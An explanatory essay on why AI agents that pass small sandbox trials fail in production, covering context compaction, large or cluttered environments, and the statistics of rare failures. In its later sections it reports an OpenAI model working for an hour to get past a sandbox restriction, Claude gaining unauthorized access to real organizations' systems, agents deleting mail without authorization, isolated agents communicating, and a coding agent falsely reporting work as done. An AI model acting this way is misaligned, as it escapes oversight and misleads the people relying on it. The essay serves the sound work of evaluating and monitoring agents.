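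Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to benchmarks having a fixed goal and keeping the agent's progress in files it can reread. A user's instructions, however, often exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The refund agent might likewise keep issuing correct refunds after it has lost the instruction that anything over 100 needs approval. A test that checks only whether the money reached the right customer would not detect this.

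### Longer windows, notes and better summaries

Developers have several ways to deal with a filling context, and some have measured effects. The simplest is a larger context window. A million tokens would hold about 500 of the refund agent's steps, so even its longest sessions would fit without compaction. But all the text would then stay in the context, including whatever distracts the agent.

Clearing out old tool results addresses that directly. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this improved results on an internal test of search agents by 29%, but in their own experiments a similar method did no better than ordinary summaries. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lengthened agents' contexts by enlarging the environment, and found that performance generally fell and that advanced context management could recover a substantial part of the loss. For models that can find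 the facts but reason poorly over long inputs, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised a small model's arithmetic score from 36% to 67%.

Memory files have a more mixed record. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the agent could consult after compaction, no model improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers. *AgentLongBench* found that current retrieval and memory systems did not reliably help agents keep track of a changing situation. A narrower kind of memory worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out the user's constraints as they arrived and append the list to each summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and on a two-option test of whether the model followed them, compliance rose from about 54% to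 between 93% and 96%. But agents don't always follow an instruction that has been preserved. In the inbox experiment, restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13.

Compacting earlier keeps more of the constraints in each summary because the history is shorter, but it also requires more summaries, which creates more chances to lose them. The best timing probably depends on the model. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. When a smaller Claude model wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6's score on the research papers didn't clearly change, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

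## The view that a larger, fuller environment is a different task

On the third view, an agent can do worse in production than in the sandbox even on a refund that takes only ten steps and leaves the context window nearly empty, as in the trial. Production holds more records, tools and leftovers from earlier work, and these change what the agent has to do at each step. Accumulated errors and a filling context would not explain the difference on such a short task.

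### One matching name or several

Suppose a customer gives only a full name, and one person in 100,000 has that name. A search for it finds a single record if no other customer has the same name. With N customers, the chance of that is

(1 − 1/100,000)^(N − 1)

| Customers (N) | Chance that the name is unique | Average number of other matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
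| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 0.007 | 5 |

In the sandbox, the agent only has to look the customer up, but in production it has to choose among six people on average. An agent that always took the first result would almost never go wrong with 50 customers, but with 500,000 it would pick the right person about 20% of the time, assuming the matches come in random order. The trial can't distinguish this agent from a careful one, and enlarging the sandbox to 1,000 customers would hardly help.

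The example is simplified, since some names are far more common than others. Growth changes the task only where the agent relies on something that isn't unique; a search by order number would find one record in a database of any size. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) lists other cases besides names, including several versions of one document, near-identical tickets and a project name that appears in two systems.

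A practitioner's blog post, *Why Your Agent Works in Dev and Panics in Prod*, makes the same argument in general terms, but gives no measurements to support it. If the test data contain only one John Smith, finding him shows only that the agent can call the search tool. The post overstates its case when it calls a passed trial "actively misleading". A pass is still informative, because an agent that can't find the only John Smith is unlikely to pick the right one from several.

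### What agents do about a second match

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things that could not be undone, such as canceling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and varied what the search showed when two reservations matched. They tested 36 older models and three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead.

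| What the search returned | Older models (average) | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models opened the second record whenever the count showed that it existed. When nothing showed this, they canceled the reservation they could see about as often as if it were the only one, so more careful models solve only part of the problem.

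The researchers then used tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a retail section much like the refund desk. No two of its customers share a name and zip code, so its tasks could not expose this kind of mistake. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 older models. The benchmark's search tool returns only the first match. When that was the wrong person, the agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, and task completion fell from 65% to 10%. Two of the newest models, which ran 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account about a fifth of the time. When the right customer came first in the database, no agent changed the wrong account.

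This is strong evidence for the third view, because adding one record made the sessions fail without lengthening the task or filling the context. It also shows that a better tool can remove the difficulty. When the search required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, no agent changed the wrong account, and completion was as high as with one customer, though the simulated customers knew their street and told the truth. Listing every match reduced the wrong changes, but agents then often revealed one customer's details to the other.

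Few real tools are as unhelpful as the one in tau-bench. Zhao and colleagues examined 418 lookup tools and found that, outside the benchmarks, about two in five of those that limit their results don't indicate that more exist. But nearly all of them return at least ten records. In the shop, where a name has six matches on average, a limit of ten would hide some matches in only about 3% of searches.

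### Hundreds of tools

Production often adds tools as well as records. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox with 315 tools. About half belong to seven applications that keep track of what has happened in them, including a messenger, a shop and a stock-trading system. These tools depend on one another, so sending a message may first require finding the recipient's ID and unblocking them. The other tools, such as a unit converter, work independently.

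The benchmark has 47 handwritten tasks, the hardest of which take more than 60 tool calls. A number called a seed determines what the applications contain at the start of a run and which tools fail during it. The agent can't predict either, but a tester can repeat the run exactly by using the same seed.

Scoring covers side effects as well as the task itself. Suppose that T entries in the applications should change, that the agent changes M of them correctly, and that it also alters M_b entries that should have stayed as they were. Then

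completion rate = M / T
misbehaving rate = M_b / T

and the agent succeeds only if the first is 1 and the second is 0. If a refund requires four changes and the agent makes all four but also edits another customer's address, its completion rate is 1 and its misbehaving rate is 0.25, so it fails.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 55% of the tasks, although its average completion rate was 86%. Three people using the same tools, with one attempt at each task, averaged 94%. GPT-5.1 succeeded on only 19%, and Li and colleagues observed that it often gave up politely after a tool error. They also tested Claude models up to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, along with Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

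Newer models do much better in a comparable sandbox, as long as it is free of complications. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested models in AppWorld, which has nine applications and 457 functions. The strongest models completed nearly every task in its original form, but far fewer after the researchers added ordinary complications, such as a message from someone else asking for a different outcome, or an error that left it unclear whether a payment had gone through.

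ComplexMCP's tasks are hard in themselves, so its 55% doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of tools. The researchers tested that separately by giving four models the same tasks with anywhere from no irrelevant tools to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once there were more than 300 tools to choose from, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. Even in 2025, the number of tools was not the main obstacle for the better models.

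Hiding most of the tools made performance worse. When the harness showed Gemini 3 Flash only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, its success rate fell to 13%. The rate was 28% with 60 tools and 37% when the model could search for tools as it worked. Claude Opus 4 showed the same pattern. This is probably because intermediate tools often don't resemble the request. For example, "send Anna a message" doesn't suggest a tool for lifting a block. A company that gives its agent a few hand-picked tools in the trial and a tool search in production may see a similar drop.

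A large tool set is also expensive. ComplexMCP's tool descriptions take up about 30,000 tokens in every model call. A task with 11 rounds of tool use needs 12 calls, so the descriptions add up to about 360,000 tokens, while the model writes about 900 tokens and the tools return 1,750. Providers charge less for repeated text. If they charge a tenth of the full price for each repeat, the 12 copies cost as much as 2.1 copies at full price (1 + 11 × 0.1).

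A large tool set can put pressure on a model's context when the tool descriptions are long. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that 120 tools for managing cloud networks take more than 166,000 tokens in some models, or nearly 1,400 per tool, compared with about 95 in ComplexMCP. As the tool set grew, models chose worse tools, and the share of requests on which they called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. The same cloud service offers 921 tools for its security product alone. *MCP-Flow* (2025) also found that accuracy fell as the number of candidate tools grew, though models trained with many candidates coped better.

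### Leftovers from earlier work

Production environments are rarely empty when an agent starts. But most benchmarks begin from an empty or very simple state, as *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) points out. This matters because agents tend to assume the environment is empty. Li and colleagues call this the "clean-slate" bias and describe it as the most pervasive failure in ComplexMCP. In their example, the shopping cart already contained a banana from an earlier session. The agent added the items the user wanted and checked out without looking in the cart, so it bought the banana too.

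Agents can also go wrong when they do look. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that another agent had submitted as finished, although the work still failed some hidden tests. The new agent received the original request and the modified files, but no hint that anything was wrong. The request and tests were the same as in the original benchmark, so only the starting state differed. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the five models scored 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than they did from a clean start.

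The median starting state already passed 98.4% of the tests, which in one sense should have made these tasks easier, but the agents treated the inherited work as nearly done. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, even though the same agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked through the inherited changes, ran the visible tests, changed nothing and reported that it had implemented the feature.

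A clean trial would also have ranked the agents wrongly. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 69% to Qwen-3.8-Flash's 51% from a clean start, but 15% to Qwen's 31% with inherited work. The drops are probably larger than an average workplace would produce, since the benchmark includes only faulty inherited work. At the refund desk, an example of such work would be a complaint that a colleague has marked as resolved without sending the money.

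Stale files cause similar trouble. *DuMateBench* (2026) added old versions, duplicates and conflicting values to the workspaces of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. At the highest level of clutter, four lost between 9 and 20 points, while the fifth, DuMate, lost less than 2. The benchmark's developers also built DuMate and may have designed it for such clutter. Even so, the spread among the other four shows that the harness affects how well the same model handles clutter.

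### Larger data or harder questions

Large environments also tend to come with harder questions, which makes the effect of size difficult to measure. Database agents, which translate questions into SQL (the standard language for querying databases), are one example. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 17–21% in early tests on Spider 2.0, a benchmark built on company-scale databases, compared with 91% on the original Spider. Spider 2.0's databases average about 800 columns each, according to *SQLAgent* (2026), but some of the benchmark's queries also run to more than 100 lines.

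That gap has since narrowed considerably. In September 2026, *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* reported a score of 85.8% on 120 Spider 2.0 questions. Systems can therefore work with large databases now, but success on one may not carry over to another. Two other systems scored 73% and 65% on Spider 2.0 but only 27% and 37% on a different company's schema (the layout of its tables and columns).

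One way to isolate the effect of size is to tell the agent where to look. *BEAVER* (2024), a benchmark drawn from private company databases, describes both its schemas and its questions as harder than those in earlier benchmarks. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) cites results in which hints about the right tables and columns roughly doubled one system's accuracy on BEAVER, from 9.5% to 18.9% averaged over seven models, so finding the right data is clearly a large part of the difficulty. But the system still failed about four questions out of five with the search mostly done for it, so much of the gap between small and large databases must come from the questions and from the data being hard to interpret.

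Comparisons within a single benchmark also show that search gets harder as databases grow. *EviLink* (2026), a method for picking out the columns a question needs, found all of them for 98% of questions on Spider 2.0's smaller schemas and 88% on its largest. *TACO* (2026) found lower accuracy on databases with more tables, but also on longer questions and questions that span several databases. In both comparisons, the questions differ between database sizes. The number of rows probably matters less than the number of tables, since the same query can run over fifty rows or a billion.

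The cleanest comparison comes from office work. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from real records and had two industry experts write eight tasks based on events there. In one condition, the agent received only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. In the other, it could see everything the employee in that job could see, up to 775 files. The tasks, scoring and three models (Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were the same in both conditions.

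| | Chosen files | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Tool calls per run | 23.2 | 34.1 |

The whole loss came from agents failing to find the evidence. Once an agent had read the right files, the hundreds of others did no harm, which suggests that irrelevant files do less harm when an agent can leave them unopened than when they are already in its context. The larger environment also made runs about 50% longer, so the extra steps may cause some of the harm from size.

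The loss of 8.7 points is modest for such a large increase in files, and with only eight tasks, the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points. On one task, however, agents did 13 points better with the full set of files, possibly because the experts had left out records that helped to make sense of the evidence. A small environment can therefore make a task harder as well as easier. The experts' selection also helped some models more than others. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files but by only 7.7 with the chosen ones, so a trial with chosen files would have understated Opus's advantage.

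Real workplaces can have far more than 775 files. The workspaces in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) contain between 1,379 and 11,020 files, some in several versions, and *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes one company's data store with millions of tables. Extrapolating to these sizes would be guesswork.

The evidence on code repositories is weaker. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) found that agents reasoned less well about code as questions widened from a single file to a whole repository, but the questions themselves also differed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) looked at comments on code that agents had submitted. Reviewers pointed to existing code outside the change more often in larger repositories, as one would expect if agents overlook more when there is more code. But the adjusted increase was too small to distinguish from the smallest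 effect the study considered interesting. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long submissions took to resolve, but it did not test whether size was the reason. None of these studies gave agents the same coding task in a small and a large repository.

### A grid that grows

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka directly changed the size of an environment, a simple game in which an agent moves around a square grid, collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. The agent sees only the 5×5 area around it, unless it spends energy to look further for one step. Some of what it sees is wrong, moves sometimes fail, hazards spread, the rules shift every 25 steps and the agent is moved to another spot every 50.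 The researchers kept these settings the same for each grid size and ran 50 games per size.

| Games won | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding Qwen3, which almost never won, the average fell from 45% to 33% and then to 31.5%. The grid's layout may explain why the largest drop came with the first increase in size. The outer ring is always wall, so a 6×6 grid has only 16 interior cells, and an agent near the middle can see them all. A 10×10 grid has 64, of which the agent normally sees at most 25 at once. The small game mostly requires acting on what is in view, while the large one also requires exploration and memory.

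But GPT-5.2's winning games also got longer as the grid grew, from 35 steps on the small grid to 85 on the large one. Longer games give errors more time to accumulate and expose the agent to more rule changes. The results are noisy too. With 50 games per size, a ten-point difference between two sizes could easily be chance, and two of the models did better on the largest grid than on the middle one.

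Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested the complications one at a time, at varying strengths. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved to another spot every ten steps, and moderate errors in what it saw seemed to help it. The researchers suggest that such disruptions can force an agent to explore. However, they ran only five games at each setting, so a single win or loss moves the score by 20 points, and the tests can't show which complication hurts performance most.

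### Settings that nobody meant to change

A trial can also differ from production in ways unrelated to size. Microsoft ran the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models. Several models built the software with Microsoft's .NET on Windows and with Python or Node.js on Linux. One switched completely from Python to .NET, which changed both the program and the way it was deployed. The harness had identified the operating system to the models, and the prompts had not specified a programming language, so this detail was enough to change their choice.

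The company had a similar problem when it tested which cloud provider agents would choose when the user had no preference. The agent chose Microsoft's Azure, but the test machine's user account was called "azureuser", which appeared in every file path, so the testers could not tell whether the agent would have chosen Azure anyway.

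## The view that a short trial gives rare behavior too few chances

Suppose the shop rebuilds its sandbox to fix all of these problems, with half a million believable customers, leftovers from earlier work, and tasks as long as the real ones. The agent handles 300 trial sessions perfectly, then does something alarming in its first week of production. This can happen even if the agent and the task haven't changed. The agent ran 140,000 sessions that week, and 300 may have been too few for the behavior to appear.

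This view attributes such surprises to exposure, the number of opportunities an agent has to do something unusual. More runs and longer runs both increase exposure, because every step is an opportunity. The shop's original trial of 30 ten-step sessions contained 300 steps. If production sessions average 30 steps, the agent takes 600,000 steps a day, 2,000 times as many as in the whole trial. Unlike the views about context and environment, this one doesn't require production to be harder than the trial.

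### What a flawless trial rules out

Let p be the chance that a session shows some unwanted behavior, and suppose that sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions in a row are free of it is

(1 − p)^n

A flawless trial is compatible with any p that doesn't make this number too small, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

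p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of trials of that size would have included at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or even no complications in their series of endoscopic operations. They state the rule for samples of more than 30.

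After 300 flawless sessions, the shop can therefore rule out rates above about 1%. But a rate of 1% would mean 200 incidents a day in production. The next table shows how likely a trial is to reveal behavior that occurs at various rates.

| How often the behavior occurs | Chance of seeing it in 30 sessions | In 300 sessions | In 3,000 sessions | Average number a day in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
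| 1 session in 100 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.2 |

Behavior that occurs in one session in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a trial of 300 sessions, yet it will appear about twice a day in production. To have a 95% chance of seeing it beforehand, the shop would need about 30,000 trial sessions, as many as production handles in a day and a half.

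The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of sessions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate how many safety failures a model will produce at a given volume. It also found that the estimates, and even the ratios between models, depended on what counted as a failure. A shop that counts every impolite reply will get a very different forecast from one that counts only payments sent to the wrong person.

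### Longer sessions as extra chances

The rule of three also applies to steps. Thirty flawless runs of 10 steps contain 300 flawless steps, so at the 95% bound the error rate could still be as high as 1% per step. At a constant 1%, as in the earlier example, an agent completes only 37% of 100-step tasks, so an agent with a perfect trial could still fail nearly two-thirds of the shop's longest refunds. An agent that unreliable would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 30 trial tasks, so this is a worst case rather than a best guess, but ruling it out takes a lot more testing. With 300 flawless 10-step runs, the worst-case completion rate for 100-step tasks rises to 90%, and with 3,000 it rises to 99%. If the error rate rises as a session goes on, the true worst-case rate is lower than these figures.

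### Rates too low to count

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by giving 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% got at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5 7B on single answers, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

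These are small models answering single questions, and an AI judge decided what was harmful. A judge's mistakes matter more as the behavior gets rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, then 30,000 trial sessions will produce about 30 false alarms and three real cases of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

Researchers can estimate how often a rare behavior occurs without running enough trials for it to appear on its own. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain answer once in 100 tries and the original would give it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. This method, called importance sampling, let them estimate rates of around one in 10,000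 from 500 samples.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did something similar for models given extra training to make a failure rarer. Their main example is a model that should compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 attempts, neither the original model nor the retrained one typically failed, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Measuring the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts. The new method reverses the change made by the training and continues in that direction, well past the original model, until failures become common. It then measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back. It needs about 1,000 labeled attempts, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates.

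However, the original method of Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights, and that of Reichherzer and colleagues requires its full word-by-word probabilities before and after training. A company that rents a model from a provider will usually have neither. Both teams also studied short answers rather than sessions in which the model uses tools.

A rate measured for one input may not hold for a close variant. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and one in five with the worst rewording. In production, thousands of customers will word the same complaint differently, so the shop can't learn how the agent will respond to them by running its own version many times.

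### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

If some inputs are much riskier than others, the riskiest ones in a small test may indicate how risky the worst inputs in a large deployment will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a method based on this idea. The method measures each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behavior. This distinguishes a query that fails one time in 50 from one that fails one time in a billion, whereas a test that asks each query once would usually record "no failure" for both.

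The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a predicted score for the riskiest query in 10,000 or in 100,000. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line.

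−log p for the riskiest query therefore shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behavior | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

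In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by a factor of thousands.

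Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because researchers can compute that without generating any answers. Angell and colleagues criticize this as a handcrafted substitute for the real risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In cases where no test query produced the behavior more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions when its standing instructions varied. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but choosing an option on a questionnaire differs greatly from taking an action with tools.

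The method assumes that test queries and production queries come from the same distribution, so it can only correct for the number of queries. The shop's invented complaints probably don't meet that condition. A developer with real traffic from an earlier model is more likely to meet it, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a way of replaying such traffic with a new model. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while going from 300 trial sessions to a month of production would mean a factor of 2,000. The shop would also need a probability for each session rather than a single result, so at 100 repetitions each, its 300 sessions would become 30,000.

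### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how longer runs of a model exposed unwanted actions that the existing, shorter pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI had built the general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company paused access to the model after it took the unwanted actions during limited, monitored internal use.

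When earlier models hit a sandbox restriction, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it had conflicting instructions about where to post its results, and it followed the ones the sandbox was meant to block. It worked on getting past the restriction for an hour and succeeded. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

In a ten-minute test, the restriction would have held against both the old and new models. If every attempt to get around a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that gives up after five attempts succeeds about 5% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time, even if it is no more skilled at each attempt. The number of chances a trial gives rare behavior therefore depends partly on the agent, and a trial that was long enough for one model may be too short for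 its successor.

But exposure doesn't explain everything in OpenAI's account. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so the chance of an unwanted action probably rose as a run went on. That fits the view about a filling context at least as well. Training the model to remember instructions helped it stay aligned through longer runs. Better recall late in a run would not have helped much if the only problem had been a fixed small risk at every step.

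OpenAI also turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in production, so the incidents seem to have been informative about other situations too. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, a form of staged release.

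In the several weeks after that, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed. The company doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't work out how high the true rate could still be. By the rule of three, zero incidents in 300 long runs would be consistent with a rate as high as 1%, and zero in 300,000 with a rate as high as one in 100,000.

### Many runs at the same time

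The number of sessions running at once can matter as well as the total. If the shop's 20,000 daily sessions last ten minutes each and are spread evenly over the day, about 140 are running at any moment. That makes nearly 10,000 pairs of agents that could interfere with each other. For example, a customer might complain by email and by chat, and two agents might each check that the order is unrefunded before either sends the money. A trial that runs one session at a time has no such pairs, however many sessions it includes.

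METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for a set of security experiments, roughly 1,200 that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. Doubling the number of agents running at once roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so problems that depend on contact between agents can grow faster than the number of runs.

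### Incidents without denominators

A reasonable objection to this view is that much of the evidence for it consists of incidents that companies chose to publish, which don't establish a rate. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of runs that went well. A company that runs its agents hundreds of millions of times will have some striking failures even if they are extremely rare, and it has more reason to write about those than about routine runs. Nobody can tell from such accounts alone whether a new model misbehaves more often than the last one or is just run more.

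Anthropic has published some incident counts along with the total number of runs, though for tests rather than production. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Four of the six were runs of the same test.

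Anthropic later found a seventh run in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests, training and other activity, and found no other cases as severe. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 3,000 times lower than the first figure. The lower figure isn't a better estimate of the same risk, because many of the added transcripts came from settings where nothing similar could have happened.

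The same investigation also raises a harder problem for the exposure view. Anthropic recreated the circumstances of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, a security exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation reflects real behavior. The behavior was therefore common in a rare situation. Anthropic's auditing before release had given no warning of it because the company had never tested an exercise like that, so even repeating the existing tests a million times might not have revealed it.

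Suppose one refund agent pays the wrong person in one session in 12,500, whatever the complaint. Another does so 80% of the time, but only on one kind of complaint, which makes up one in 10,000. Each will make an average of 1.6 wrong payments a day. If the shop runs the same 30 trial tasks 1,000 times each, it has a 91% chance of catching the first agent's mistake but only about a 0.3% chance of catching the second's, because the 30 tasks would have to include that kind of complaint. If it instead runs 30,000 different complaints drawn from real ones, the chance is 91% for each agent. The n in the rule of three should therefore be the number of independent cases, which is smaller than the number of runs when tasks are repeated.

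Besides addressing sample size, Anthropic is adding tests that run for thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and settings with several agents.

A defender of the exposure view can accept all this, since meeting more situations is also a kind of exposure. But a rare complaint with a high failure rate is also a model gap, meaning a condition that the trial left out. If the exposure view includes such cases, it is hard to separate from the view about a larger environment.

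Comparing failure rates rather than incident counts would show how much of the difference between trial and production comes from the number of runs. If production differs from the trial only in volume, the same share of sessions should fail in both. With a true failure rate of up to about 1%, a trial of 300 sessions could plausibly find no failures by chance. At a rate of 3%, the chance of finding none would be only about 1 in 10,000, so if production fails that often, the shop should look for something else that changed.

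## Is the number of steps or the length of the context to blame?

Long sessions have both more steps and more text, so a low score on them doesn't show which caused it. If a long context is the cause, the shop can shorten it by compacting earlier, clearing out old tool results or handing a dispute to a fresh agent with a brief summary. If every step is another chance to go wrong, the shop would have to cut the number of steps or check more of them. A shorter context wouldn't help in that case, and it may hurt if it leaves out something the agent needs.

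The answer also affects how to enlarge a trial. A team can imitate a long context with little effort by starting ten-step tasks with an old session already in the window, but it has to run long tasks to test the effect of many steps.

### A running sum

Models might fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that tests only how well models carry out a plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, meaning one message and one reply, it gets a word and has to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the right answers to "apple" followed by "chair" are 40 and 25. The model doesn't have to plan, because each message gives it the next word to add,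 and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs.

Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered directly, without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on, although a constant reliability of about 0.955 per turn would also have led to mistakes in about half of the runs by then. Sinha and colleagues measured this accuracy by checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

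Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. They made one version with every answer correct and others with a chosen share wrong, then compared accuracy at turn 100.

Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when the history contained no errors, and the more errors it contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a transcript full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum.

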